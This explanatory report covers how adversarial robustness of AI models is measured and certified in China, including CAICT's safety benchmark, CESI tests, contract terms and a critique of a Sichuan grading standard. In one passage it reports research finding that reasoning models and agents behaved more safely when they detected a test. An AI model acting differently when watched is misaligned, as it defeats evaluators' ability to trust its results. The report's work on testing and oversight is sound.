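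After collecting 175 such pictures, the tester arranges the model's features for them in a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. Each direction has a weight, and pᵢ is its share of the total weight. With r directions,

DBSE = 1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) ÷ log r.

If four directions have equal shares, DBSE is 0, which indicates a complicated boundary. If one direction has 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, DBSE is about 0.32, which indicates a simpler boundary and supposedly a more robust model.

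Wu and colleagues tested nine types of network on three image collections. DBSE rose after adversarial training, as it should, while ROBY, an older attack-free measure, moved the wrong way. On three of the networks, DBSE had a rank correlation above 0.85 with each of five other measures, where 1 means an identical order. One of those measures was accuracy under PGD, calculated from the attack success rate, for which they cite *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022), from China's National University of Defense Technology.

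| | RDI | DBSE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures needed | Ordinary test pictures | Blends near the class boundary |
| Average time | 4.4 seconds | 962 seconds |
| PGD test in the same paper | 133 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Known limit | Unsuitable for models with very low accuracy | Unstable below about 150 blends |

Speed is a reason to use RDI but not DBSE. Wu and colleagues report that DBSE takes 55 per cent less time than another measure, but that measure took 2,096 seconds, and DBSE still took almost 13 times as long as their PGD test. They also describe DBSE as a black-box method, but the tester needs the model's confidence scores and features, which many interfaces do not return.

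Neither number includes a budget, so neither can show whether a model meets a requirement such as 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 8. RDI also does not correspond to a fixed accuracy. One model had an RDI of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and another had 0.36 on a harder dataset, but both had about 25 per cent accuracy under attacks with different budgets.

The reasoning behind RDI also has a gap, because RDI measures distances between features while the attacker changes pixels. Two models could both have an RDI of 0.6 even if a change of 8 steps per pixel moves the features by 2 in one and by 12 in the other. The second would be much easier to fool. Song and colleagues suggest using RDI as a training target, but training could then directly improve a model's RDI without making the model more robust. For now, both measures are better suited to comparing versions of a model during development than to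 use in a contract.

### What a proof costs

An attack test always leaves open the possibility that a better attack exists. Formal verification, the proof method in the 2023 part of the ISO/IEC series, can rule this out for a given photograph by proving that no alteration within the budget changes the model's answer.

Exact proofs take a lot of computation because of how networks calculate. In a common design, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. When the attacker's budget is small, the verifier can show that many units will always receive a positive number, or always a negative one, whatever the attacker does. Each remaining unit could receive either, which doubles the number of cases to check. With 30 such units there are about a billion cases, and with 300 there are more than 10⁹⁰. Good software rules out many cases at once, but in the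 worst case the number still doubles with each such unit. *深度神经网络鲁棒性评估方法* (Xia, 2023), a set of graduate seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, therefore limits exact calculation to small networks of this type.

Tracking only the range of values each unit can take requires less computation. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network copies it to two units and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer prove a true statement. Song and colleagues likewise complain that the guaranteed limits are often too conservative to be useful in practice.

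Randomized smoothing, which works on larger models, adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that answer stays the same for any alteration up to a certain total size, with a small chance of error from the sampling. *基于随机平滑的通用黑盒认证防御* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method for owners who will not share their model's structure or parameters. The guarantee applies to the noisy voting system, so a developer who sells the original model without the voting cannot claim it.

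The guarantee can be limited to small changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, an answer that wins at least 99 per cent of the vote is safe against a total change of about 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values in a traffic-sign photograph by 8 steps out of 255 makes a total change of about 12.2. Testing 1,000 photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of each also requires 10 million runs of the model.

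Proofs and attacks are most informative together. Suppose an attack leaves the traffic-sign model correct on 690 of 1,000 photographs, and a verifier proves that 420 of them are safe within the same budget. The model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget then lies between 42 and 69 per cent. The laboratory can narrow the range with a stronger attack or a better proof, and it should report the remaining 270 photographs as undecided.

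### In defence of attack tests

Supporters of attack tests can reply that anyone can check a successful attack. The laboratory gives the developer the altered photograph, and the developer runs the model on it and sees the wrong answer. The result does not depend on a theory about clusters or smooth boundaries, and the developer can use the photograph to repair the model. On this view, masked gradients and short query limits are reasons to use stronger attacks, and AutoAttack already removes much of the tester's freedom to choose a weak one.

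They can add that the alternatives also depend on attacks to show that they work. Song and colleagues call the attack success rate the gold standard and judge RDI by how well it agrees with that rate. Four of the five measures that Wu and colleagues compared with DBSE also need adversarial examples. If the attack is weak, agreement with it could simply mean that the new measure repeats the attack's mistakes.

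A preprint by Durgule, an independent researcher, gives some indirect reason to doubt that measuring a model's geometry can replace counting its failures. He recorded each step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified pictures per model. The way the error rose and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar in models with substantially different accuracy under attack. The number of steps before the model made a mistake separated them better. He used a single small network design and did not test RDI or DBSE.

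The reply is convincing where the attack succeeds. If the laboratory fools the model on 31 per cent of photographs, a buyer should not accept any theoretical measure as evidence that the model meets a 70 per cent requirement. The reply is much weaker where the attack fails, because the result then depends on how hard the tester tried. A buyer who receives a good score should ask for the attack settings, the results at an unlimited budget and at least one black-box result before relying on it.

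## Commissioning a test from CAICT or an electronics institute

An outside laboratory will attack a model with no limit on changes to the input, or repeat a test without the model's parameters, only if a client orders it. The client may be the model's developer or a company that intends to buy it. The client can enter the model in a round of tests that an institute has designed and scheduled, or commission a test to its own specification. Rounds are useful for comparing models because every entrant faces the same kind of test. But a general round won't establish whether the traffic-sign model keeps 70 per cent accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8.

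### CAICT's rounds and certificates

CAICT runs its AI safety evaluations in rounds. For 2026, it invited Chinese companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI. Besides models, the round had tests for platforms on which companies develop large models, AI smartphones, and agents that automate security work.

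CAICT also certifies products for particular industries. According to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*, its laboratory CTTL gave a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to a model from the car website Autohome. The certificate's title refers to capability, not robustness, so a buyer can ask for the test report to check whether the laboratory ran an attack test.

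New testing services often follow government policy. When CAICT opened its first assessments of AI platforms for marketing and customer service, it cited the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy and later government guidance on AI agents. Clients in a first batch have no earlier results for comparison, so they should ask for the underlying figures as well as a grade.

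### The AI Safety Benchmark

The AI Safety Benchmark is the CAICT service closest to an attack test. CAICT built it with more than 30 organisations through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, and released the first results in April 2024. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the benchmark has more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, including adversarial attacks, leading prompts and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model processes. The items cover more than 30 types of risk, grouped under legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics.

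The question bank contains a million items, but a laboratory may not use all of them to test each model. At one answer per second, a full run would take more than 11 days, so a laboratory has good reason to use a sample. The client should ask how many items the laboratory used and how it chose them.

CAICT has given more detail about its test for models that write code. The testers take code from real open-source projects, turn it into samples that contain a risk, and use prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions. The test set has over 15,000 items and covers 9 programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. Using real code makes the test more realistic, but a model may have seen the same public projects in training.

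The size of the set matters when a client wants results for its own product. There are 9 × 14 × 13 = 1,638 possible combinations of language, function and attack. If CAICT spread 15,000 items evenly over them, each attack method would have about 1,150 items, which is plenty, but each combination would have only about 9, so a single failure would change its score by 11 percentage points. A company that sells a tool for completing Python code should therefore pay for extra Python completion items instead of relying on the few in the general set.

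The number of attack methods is also a poor measure of their strength. A tester can send each malicious instruction once, or rewrite it ten times after each refusal, and report "13 attack methods" in both cases. In tests of language models, the number of attempts and the tester's freedom to adapt affect attack strength much as the perturbation budget does in tests with images.

CAICT revised the benchmark in 2025. Version 2.0 has five parts: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier risks. The five categories that ChinAI lists for the 2026 round are different, and include the safety of platforms and infrastructure. A contract or certificate should give the version and the name of the individual test, because "CAICT's AI safety benchmark" alone could mean several tests.

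### What CAICT has published

In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection. It did not publicly say which scores belonged to which companies, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks. Readers could learn something about the models as a group from such results, but could not use them to choose a model.

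The July 2025 results for coding models are more informative. CAICT tested 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek, and put them in four classes.

| Risk class | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 | 7% |
| Low | 3 | 20% |
| Medium | 9 | 60% |
| High | 2 | 13% |

CAICT reports most results anonymously, but the totals show that at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models were in the medium- or high-risk class, because only four models in the whole test did better than medium. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about the other two companies. All four GLM models could have been in the best two classes, and the two DeepSeek models could both have been low-risk or both high-risk.

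A risk class is also less useful than an attack success rate. If high risk began at 20 per cent, a model that failed on 19 per cent of attacks and one that failed on 6 per cent might both be rated "medium", although attacks on the first would succeed about three times as often. A developer who receives only the class cannot tell whether an update has improved a model that stays in the same class.

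Some of CAICT's other figures need a baseline. ChinAI quotes a CAICT finding that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, rose by 200 per cent when testers used leading prompts. Taken literally, this means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to use the model. The client should insist on seeing the rates with and without leading prompts, and the number of prompts behind each.

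CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, also tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes. A laboratory that checks only final answers would miss this, so the test plan should specify whether visible reasoning counts as output.

Peking University researchers found a different weakness in R1. When they asked about "the distance between two paths in a tree", the model got stuck in endless reasoning and gave no answer. Random characters could have the same effect. If the laboratory treats such a response as a timeout and removes it from the total, as the Sichuan association allows for network and system faults, the results will omit a successful attack. The plan should therefore set a maximum response time and count a model that exceeds it as having failed,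 unless the laboratory finds a fault in the connection.

CAICT has also published tests that have little to do with robustness because they measure errors on unaltered questions. In one, all 15 models invented facts in more than 10 per cent of cases, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT puts the figure for multimodal models above 30 per cent.

CAICT was at least still releasing test results every quarter when ChinAI checked in 2025. The benchmark group SuperCLUE had last updated its safety test in January 2024, and the files for Flames, a test from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, dated from December 2023.

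### CESI and the Fifth Institute

A client who wants CESI to test conformity with a standard (标准符合性测试) should first ask which standard, since this determines whether the test covers robustness. For the traffic-sign classifier, the natural choice is GB/T 45225, the standard for deep learning algorithms, which has robustness indicators. For a language model, GB/T 45288.2 is not enough because it contains no attack test.

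"Conformity" is also hard to interpret when a standard mainly explains how to calculate a score. A model cannot pass or fail until somebody sets a threshold, and the thresholds in GB/T 45225 are only guidance. A statement that a model "conforms to GB/T 45225" should include the assessment level, the indicators the laboratory applied and the threshold for each.

A client can also commission a test against a group standard. *13 项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2025), a list of new standards from the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), includes T/CESA 1436.1-2025 on evaluating language models. The standard is meant to guide testing bodies and sets out the dimensions, tasks, indicators and methods for assessing a model's capabilities. CESA's summary does not mention attacks, so a client would need to check whether the full text covers them before ordering a test. CESA is also easy to confuse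 with CESI, which is an institute. A T/CESA number on a report identifies only the standard, so it does not show which laboratory ran the test.

The industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute, also known as CEPREI or 赛宝, has its roots in reliability and environmental testing of electronic products, which is relevant to part of the traffic-sign problem. Heat can make a camera's pictures noisier and vibration can blur them, so a laboratory could expose the camera to both and run the resulting pictures through the classifier. This would measure the classifier's robustness to natural change, whereas testing the camera alone would show only whether the camera withstands the heat and vibration. Neither test involves an attacker.

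A client who wants an attack test from the Fifth Institute should ask for a sample report, the proposed attack settings, and an accreditation list that includes the standard, as they would with CAICT or CESI.

In its 2026 report, CAICT acknowledges that results are hard to compare between institutions because the industry has not agreed on test methods, standards for test data or indicators. Another institute under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, has been recruiting companies and experts to build its own safety benchmark. It considers existing frameworks inadequate, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. If one institute rates a model "medium risk" and another rates it "low", the difference may be due entirely to their tests.

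### Protocols, failures and authorship

The choice between entering CAICT's benchmark and ordering a CESI test under a national standard involves a trade-off in what outsiders can check.

| | CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark | CESI test under GB/T 45225 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | CAICT describes the risks, the attacks and the size of the question bank in outline | Anyone can consult the standard, but the test plan has to settle what it leaves open |
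| Failures | CAICT has published totals for each risk class, mostly without names | A certificate of conformity identifies only a model that passed |
| Who wrote the test | CAICT, with other organisations in AIIA | CESI heads the list of drafting bodies |

Another laboratory cannot repeat a test from an outline of the protocol. It would need the test items, the attack code, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counts as harmful. CAICT's report describes a more open approach in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation develops Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language models. A developer can run such a test itself and dispute a result item by item. But the developer can also train the model on any questions that come with the tools.

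Lists of certificates leave out failures even when every certificate is accurate. Suppose 20 companies enter a round, 12 pass, and the institute names only those 12. A buyer can't tell the eight that failed from companies that never entered, or see how close the 12 that passed came to failing. CAICT's totals for coding models are better because they at least show how common poor results were. A buyer can ask each supplier whether it has entered a round in the past year and, if it has, for the full report.

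### One institute in several roles

Besides testing, CAICT serves as the secretariat of AIIA, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to an announcement on the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). CAICT drafted the voluntary safety commitments that AIIA published in December 2024 and that 22 companies have signed. It plans to work with the signatories to put an expanded version into practice, partly through testing. It also leads work on an industry standard for how organisations manage AI risks. A company might therefore be tested by the same body that drafted the commitments it signed and led work on the standard it follows.

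CAICT argues that assessing the safety of large models scientifically requires the industry's participation. It says the field lacks a platform where leading and smaller companies can develop tests together, and that companies differ widely in their ability to test their own models. Companies also know which attacks their products face. An institute that brings them together can collect this knowledge, get them to agree on a method, and apply it to everyone in the same way. Running the test also exposes mistakes in the standard. For example, a tester who tried to calculate the degree of model extraction would soon notice that the Sichuan association's definition doesn't match its formula.

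Critics can object that the companies under test then help decide what the test contains. A company may, in good faith, propose the attacks it knows best, which its model is likely to resist already. It may also learn the style of the questions, if not the questions themselves. CAICT also has a reason not to look for attacks in its benchmark that are too weak, since finding one would cast doubt on certificates it had already issued, some of them perhaps to members of the alliance it helps run.

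CAICT has close ties to some of the companies whose models it tests. *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) that checks whether models answer safety questions correctly, has 12 authors, nine from Alibaba and two from CAICT. Alibaba also supplied nine of the 15 models in the July 2025 round. Ant Group, which tested DeepSeek's model with CAICT, is an affiliate of Alibaba, a competitor of DeepSeek. In its 2026 report, CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among others, for their guidance and support.

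None of this shows that CAICT favoured anyone, and the July results are some evidence that it did not. At least five of Alibaba's models were rated medium or high risk even though the company cooperated with the institute. But anonymity weakens this evidence, because a bad rating does a company little harm if nobody can connect it to a particular model. The arrangement also affects the choice of test questions as much as the scoring, so a test could be incomplete even if CAICT scored it strictly.

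Combining the roles is reasonable while methods are immature, because few people understand the attacks and many of them work for developers. The objection is stronger when a buyer relies on the certificate for a dangerous use. For a car, the buyer could ask a second laboratory that did not help write the test to repeat a sample of it and add an attack of its own. If the second laboratory finds many more failures, the buyer knows that the original test was too weak.

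### What to fix in the contract

An institute's standard order form is unlikely to specify all the choices that determine a robustness score. For the traffic-sign model, the client could attach a page like the one below.

| Item | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Version | The model file with the recorded hash, and the software that resizes photographs |
| Access | Model files for a white-box test, and an interface for a black-box test |
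| Perturbation budget | Up to 8 steps per pixel value, with extra results at 4, 16 and 255 |
| Data | 1,000 photographs from the roads where the car will drive, half of which the developer has never seen |
| Pass mark | At least 70 per cent accuracy under attack, counted over all 1,000 |
| Retest | After any change to the model file or the resizing software |

The version is harder to define for a chatbot because its behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the documents it can search and the filters around it. CAICT recommends testing the configuration, outside data and safeguards before a model goes live, and the contract should list all of them. If the laboratory tests the model over the internet, it cannot calculate a hash, and the developer could change the model during the test. The developer should promise not to, and the laboratory can run the same 50 prompts on the first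 and last days to look for a change.

CAICT notes that companies building on another developer's model often do not know its training data or parameters. Such a company can't promise a white-box test unless the original developer agrees or has published the model files. It should check whether either condition is met before signing a testing contract.

A black-box test also needs a high enough query limit. The method that estimates gradients from 50 random directions uses 2,000 queries per photograph over 20 steps, or 2 million for 1,000 photographs. At a limit of 60 queries a minute, the test would take about 23 days. If the laboratory has booked three days, it will have to cut the number of photographs or weaken the attack. The developer should raise the limit for the test account, and the laboratory should report how many queries it used.

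The test account should otherwise look like a customer's. CAICT's report cites research in which reasoning models, and agents with memory, behaved more safely when they detected a test than in ordinary use. The laboratory can disguise some attacks as routine work and clear the model's memory between items so that earlier questions do not reveal the test.

The client may have to supply more test data than it expects. CAICT reports that the car industry still lacks test sets for AI in driving and in the cabin. The contract should specify who collects and labels the photographs, and who may keep them afterwards. The developer will want the altered photographs that fooled the model so that it can repair the model, but they are no longer a fair test once the model has trained on them. The laboratory can hand over half and keep the other half, with the original photographs, for the retest.

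Even with a clear pass mark, a score of about 70 per cent on 1,000 photographs has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A model that scores 69 or 71 per cent could therefore be on either side of 70 on the roads as a whole. The parties can share this risk by agreeing that the measured score decides. Or the buyer can require the whole margin to lie above 70, which takes a score of about 73 per cent with 1,000 photographs or 71 with 10,000.

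The retest clause should require the laboratory to run the attack again on the new version. Reusing the altered photographs from the old test is cheaper, but those alterations exploited the old version's weaknesses. A small update can make many of them stop working while leaving the model just as easy to fool with new ones.

A retest also needs a rule for small differences. Suppose accuracy under attack rises from 69 to 70 per cent on the same 1,000 photographs, because the new version correctly classifies 70 that the old one got wrong but misclassifies 60 that the old one got right. If the two versions were equally robust, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 11 among 130 changed results. The laboratory should therefore not call this gap of 10 an improvement, even though the new version has reached the pass mark. The contract should also set the price of a retest, or the developer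 will have a reason to describe every update as too minor to need one.

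## A defence electronics institute's grading scheme with a level for military use

CAICT and CESI are civilian institutes, but bodies from the defence industry also help to write China's robustness standards. SAMR's text of GB/T 42888-2023, the national standard for assessing the security of machine learning algorithms, lists 34 drafting bodies, including the Fifteenth Research Institute of CETC and the Beijing Institute of Computer Technology and Applications. CETC is a wholly state-owned group. In *A Model Company*, Luce (2012) described its declared goals as making advanced electronics for China's military and drawing on civilian technology.

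### Defence institutes on a civilian drafting list

CETC's 15th institute supplies the defence industry with computers. *The National Computer Quality Supervising Center (NCTC)* (Song, Zuga and Pecht, 2013) lists among the institute's projects the launch of China's first satellite in 1970 and of an intercontinental missile into the South Pacific in 1980. The institute also had a civilian testing business. In 2013 it held 80 per cent of the company behind a national test centre for computer products, which had expanded into information security. The company existed because regulators had decided that a third-party inspector should be a separate legal entity, although the centre still belonged to the institute administratively. An institute that sells security tests has a commercial reason to help write a security standard, whatever military work it does.

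The Beijing institute probably belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state-owned missile maker. A US export control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018), places a "706th Research Institute", also called the Beijing Institute of Computer Applications and Simulation Technology, under CASIC's Second Academy. That name is close to the drafter's but not identical, and the rule gives no Chinese names to compare. The US government restricted exports to the academy and its institutes because it saw an unacceptable risk that the goods would be put to military use.

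The Beijing institute has taken part in this work for longer than CETC's 15th institute. It was listed as a drafter of the 2021 consultation draft, *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues, 2021), and it helped compile TC260's white paper of May 2023. CETC's institute joined between the 2021 draft and the final text. Beihang University, another of the 34 drafters, also has defence ties. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, lists the university among the "Seven Sons of Defense" in its database of China's defence industrial base.

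An institute on the list took part in the drafting and probably saw the text before the public did. The list doesn't show which clauses the institute wrote, because the standard names the individual drafters without their employers. The order of the list is a poor guide to influence, since CESI comes last while a company bearing its name comes first. The list also doesn't show whether an institute later used the standard, for weapons or anything else.

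Some bodies may join the drafting of a standard mainly for the credit or the money. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *深圳标准领域 2024年度专项资金拟资助奖励计划标准制修订类项目清单*, a list of proposed subsidies for standards work, has a column for whether the applicant led the drafting or only took part. It proposes a general subsidy for a local company that took part in revising an international standard for electric car chargers. The list shows that being named as a participant can mean little, though it does not establish that either defence institute received such a payment.

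### A Sichuan standard led by CETC's 30th institute

A defence institute's influence is much clearer in T/CSAS 0030-2025, the group standard that contains the Sichuan association's eight-step white-box test. CETC's 30th institute, in the Sichuan capital Chengdu, led the drafting. It proposed the project to the association in August 2024, according to the drafting group's note of April 2025. Experts approved the project that December, and the group finished a draft in March 2025. The association issued the standard on 28 November 2025, and it took effect on 29 December.

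The 30th institute does both military and civilian work. Jobui's *Company Overview*, a jobs-site profile and therefore a weak source, dates the institute to 1965, lists more than 4,800 employees and describes military work as its foundation. OpenSanctions' *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, 30th Research Institute (CETC-30)* gives its other name as the Southwest Communication Research Institute and shows that it is on a US government list of parties facing trade restrictions.

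Only three other bodies are on the final drafting list: a network security company with CETC's name, the southwest branch of a joint laboratory for data security, and Wenzhou University of Technology. The participants in April 2025 included a Chengdu data security company but not the university. The standard is better evidence of a defence institute's own views than GB/T 42888, because the 30th institute led this small group, while CETC's 15th institute was one of 34 drafters of GB/T 42888.

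### What the drafters borrowed and added

The Sichuan standard lists GB/T 42888-2023 and GB/T 45225-2025 as normative references, along with the national AI vocabulary, but it relies on only small parts of them.

| Part of T/CSAS 0030-2025 | Origin |
|---|---|
| General AI terms | GB/T 41867 and GB/T 42888 |
| Definition of adversarial example | GB/T 45225, with changes |
| Degree of model extraction, average number of queries | GB/T 45225, clause 4.8 |
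| Overall structure and assessment process | Based partly on GB/T 42888, according to the drafting note |
| White-box and black-box steps, refusal rate, thresholds, weighted score | No source given |

The Sichuan standard makes only the terminology of GB/T 42888 binding. It also follows the national standard's general plan of pairing each set of security requirements with assessment methods, but it divides the material between classifiers and generative models rather than between technology and services. A supplier whose algorithm has a grade under the Sichuan standard therefore can't claim that the algorithm has passed an assessment under GB/T 42888.

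The idea of levels may also have come from the national standards. GB/T 45225 has a clause on assessment levels, and clause 4.2 of GB/T 42888 may grade its requirements, depending on the translation. The drafting note does not mention a source for the four levels, and determining whether they came from the standards would require comparing them with the full Chinese texts.

A fourth normative reference is hard to trace. The scheme cites "GB/T 0001—2025" as a framework for security over the life of data, but recent national standards have five-digit numbers. The citation may be a misprint, perhaps of a group standard's number. An assessor who needs the framework can ask the association which document it means.

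Some of the added requirements would improve an assessment. The developer of a classifier has to keep test data separate from training data, which guards against a model that has memorised the answers. Developers must also maintain a library of attack cases, record each version, and add new attacks after security exercises or credible reports of a threat. For classifiers, the standard requires adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs. The tester should then include attacks that the developer didn't use in training.

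### Four levels and their example thresholds

The standard has four security levels. Its drafters say the strict level is usually for "national security, military or other" settings that need very high assurance. The table gives their example thresholds. The attack success rate applies to classifiers and the refusal rate to generative models.

| Level | Intended use | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Degree of extraction | Average queries |
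|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (基础级) | Low risk, no sensitive data | Over 30% | Under 30% | Over 30% | Under 5 |
| Standard (标准级) | Medium risk | At most 30% | At least 30% | At most 30% | At least 5 |
| Enhanced (增强级) | High risk, such as sensitive industries | At most 10% | At least 90% | At most 10% | At least 10 |
| Strict (严格级) | Extreme risk, including military use | At most 5% | At least 95% | At most 5% | At least 30 |

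The basic level is effectively a failing mark, because it has no upper limit on attack success. A classifier that fails under every attack still rates "basic", and a buyer who sees that word on a certificate could easily think the model met a minimum.

The query limit, by contrast, is low. An attack that estimates gradients using 2,000 queries per photograph could fool a classifier every time, and the classifier would still rate "strict" on this indicator. The threshold makes more sense for chatbots, where a person typing prompts may well give up before the thirtieth attempt.

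The refusal rate has a different weakness, because a chatbot that refuses every request scores 100 per cent. GB/T 45654 includes questions that a model should answer, but the Sichuan standard's indicators have no counterpart, so an assessor would need to add one.

The thresholds also leave out much of the strict level's description, which includes stability in harsh or extreme conditions. None of the four indicators measures accuracy in fog, smoke or sensor noise. The standard does call for robustness tools and stress tests when assessing classifiers, but it doesn't link their results to a level. A camera system for military use could therefore be rated "strict" on all its indicators and still fail in smoke.

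### One network, three grades

The Sichuan standard gives the white-box tester the training data and code as well as the model files. But neither its white-box nor its black-box procedure fixes a perturbation budget, an attack algorithm or a number of steps. The only limit is a note to the definition of adversarial example, which describes the changes as usually hard for people to notice. The ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues attacked show how much the choice of budget could change a grade:

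| Network | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, attack success rate | 0% | 17.6% | 50% |
| SimpleCNN, grade | Strict | Standard | Basic |
| VGG-16, attack success rate | 0% | 0% | 50.5% |
| VGG-16, grade | Strict | Strict | Basic |

Mahmood's team judged all three budgets unnoticeable when printed, so a laboratory testing printed ballots could use any of them and still meet the Sichuan definition. SimpleCNN would rate anywhere from "strict" to "basic", depending on the budget. VGG-16 would fall from the highest level to the lowest if the budget rose from 8 to 16. A weak attack, such as one whose gradients had vanished, could change the grade just as much.

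The assessment team also decides how much computing power to use. The standard describes a basic and an enhanced test environment, and the team can choose between them according to its circumstances or use a cloud service. In the example configurations, the basic environment can have a single Nvidia A100 processor and the enhanced one has up to eight. A team using the enhanced environment could try more starting points and more steps in the same time, so two laboratories could both follow the standard and give the same classifier different grades because one had a larger hardware budget.

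The level can also depend on the counting rule. The traffic-sign model would rate "standard" with an attack success rate of 25 per cent, but "basic" under the reading that gives 31 per cent. The standard sets no minimum number of samples, so a model would rate "strict" after a test of 20 attacks in which one succeeded. A buyer should ask for the budget, the attack settings and the raw counts before relying on a grade.

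### An extraction limit that guessing exceeds

The strict level allows a degree of model extraction of at most 5 per cent. This limit is a problem whether the laboratory uses the standard's written definition, which measures a difference in performance, or its formula, which counts matching answers.

Under the formula, agreement that owes nothing to copying counts against the original. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, and the substitute picks a class at random. Whatever the original answers, the substitute has a 1 in 10 chance of matching it, so

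expected agreement = 1 ÷ 10 = 10 per cent.

With ten classes, a substitute model that guesses at random agrees with the original about 10 per cent of the time, which is twice the strict limit even though the attacker has learned nothing. To get below the 5 per cent limit, the substitute would have to disagree with the original more often than chance. With two classes, such as marked and blank ballots, guessing gives about 50 per cent agreement, and the model is rated "basic".

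More accurate models do even worse. If the original is right on a share a of the inputs and the substitute on a share b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, because both are right on at least that share. Two traffic-sign models that are each 92 per cent accurate must therefore agree on at least 84 per cent of photographs. If the substitute is 92 per cent accurate, agreement can be 5 per cent or less only if the original is at most 13 per cent accurate. No useful classifier would meet the strict limit against an accurate substitute, even one built without querying the original.

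Under the written definition, the thresholds wrongly give higher ratings to models that are easier to copy. If an attacker builds a copy whose accuracy is only 3 points below the original's, the difference is 3 per cent and the original rates "strict". If the copy is 40 points worse, the original rates only "basic". The table makes sense only if a low figure is good, which suggests that whoever set the thresholds was thinking of the formula, not the written definition.

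One repair is to subtract the agreement reached by a comparison model trained without the original's answers. If that model agrees with the original on a share c of the inputs and the substitute on a share s, then

gain from copying = (s − c) ÷ (1 − c).

If the comparison model agrees on 84 per cent of photographs and the substitute on 92 per cent, the gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.16, or 50 per cent. A substitute that also agrees on 84 per cent has a gain of zero. The limits of 30, 10 and 5 per cent would be attainable on this scale, but somebody would still have to justify them.

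### Two "standard" ratings that add up to "strict"

An annex shows how to grade a model that generates text. The assessor asks the model questions that call for prohibited content, taking some from a public collection and writing others. The model refuses 96 per cent of them. The assessor then trains a substitute model with the same architecture on the first model's answers, compares the two on the same test set, and reports a degree of extraction of 5 per cent. Both results rate "strict".

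To combine them, the assessor turns each result into a score out of 100. The standard gives no general rule for this step, but the example gives the refusal rate a score of 96 and the extraction result a score of 95. The obvious reading is that a refusal rate counts as it stands and a degree of extraction is subtracted from 100. Each score has a weight of 0.5, so the total is

0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 95 = 95.5.

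The weights come from three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing the group's results. In the example, five AI security experts arrived at equal weights, which the standard also permits when no experts are available.

A total below 25 is "basic", from 25 "standard", from 50 "enhanced" and from 75 "strict". The problem is that these equal bands do not match the thresholds for the separate indicators. Other results with the same weights and scoring method are as follows.

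| Refusal rate | Degree of extraction | Separate ratings | Total | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | Standard and standard | 75 | Strict |
| 60% | 10% | Standard and enhanced | 75 | Strict |
| 30% | 30% | Standard and standard | 50 | Enhanced |
| 29% | 31% | Basic and basic | 49 | Standard |

A chatbot that answers a quarter of prohibited questions, and whose substitute matches it a quarter of the time, is rated "standard" on both measures, but its total score puts it in the level described for military use. The chatbot in the second row gets the same overall rating, although it fails to refuse 40 per cent of prohibited questions.

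Raising the strict band to 95 would remove these cases, but a good result could still offset a worse one in the weighted average. A model that refused everything and had a degree of extraction of 10 per cent would score 95 and be rated "strict", although its extraction result was only "enhanced". It would be safer to use the lowest of the separate levels as the overall level. An assessor may be able to do this and still follow the standard, because the main text instructs the assessor to consider all the indicators together and calculate the weighted score, but the bands appear only in the informative annex.

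The 5 per cent extraction result is also hard to interpret for text. The main formula is based on whether two models make the same prediction, which works for a label such as "stop sign". Two chatbots rarely produce the same paragraph word for word, even when they give the same information. A test that required identical text would therefore show almost no extraction even if an attacker had copied the model well. The annex refers instead to the similarity of the outputs, but gives no way to measure it and no cut-off.

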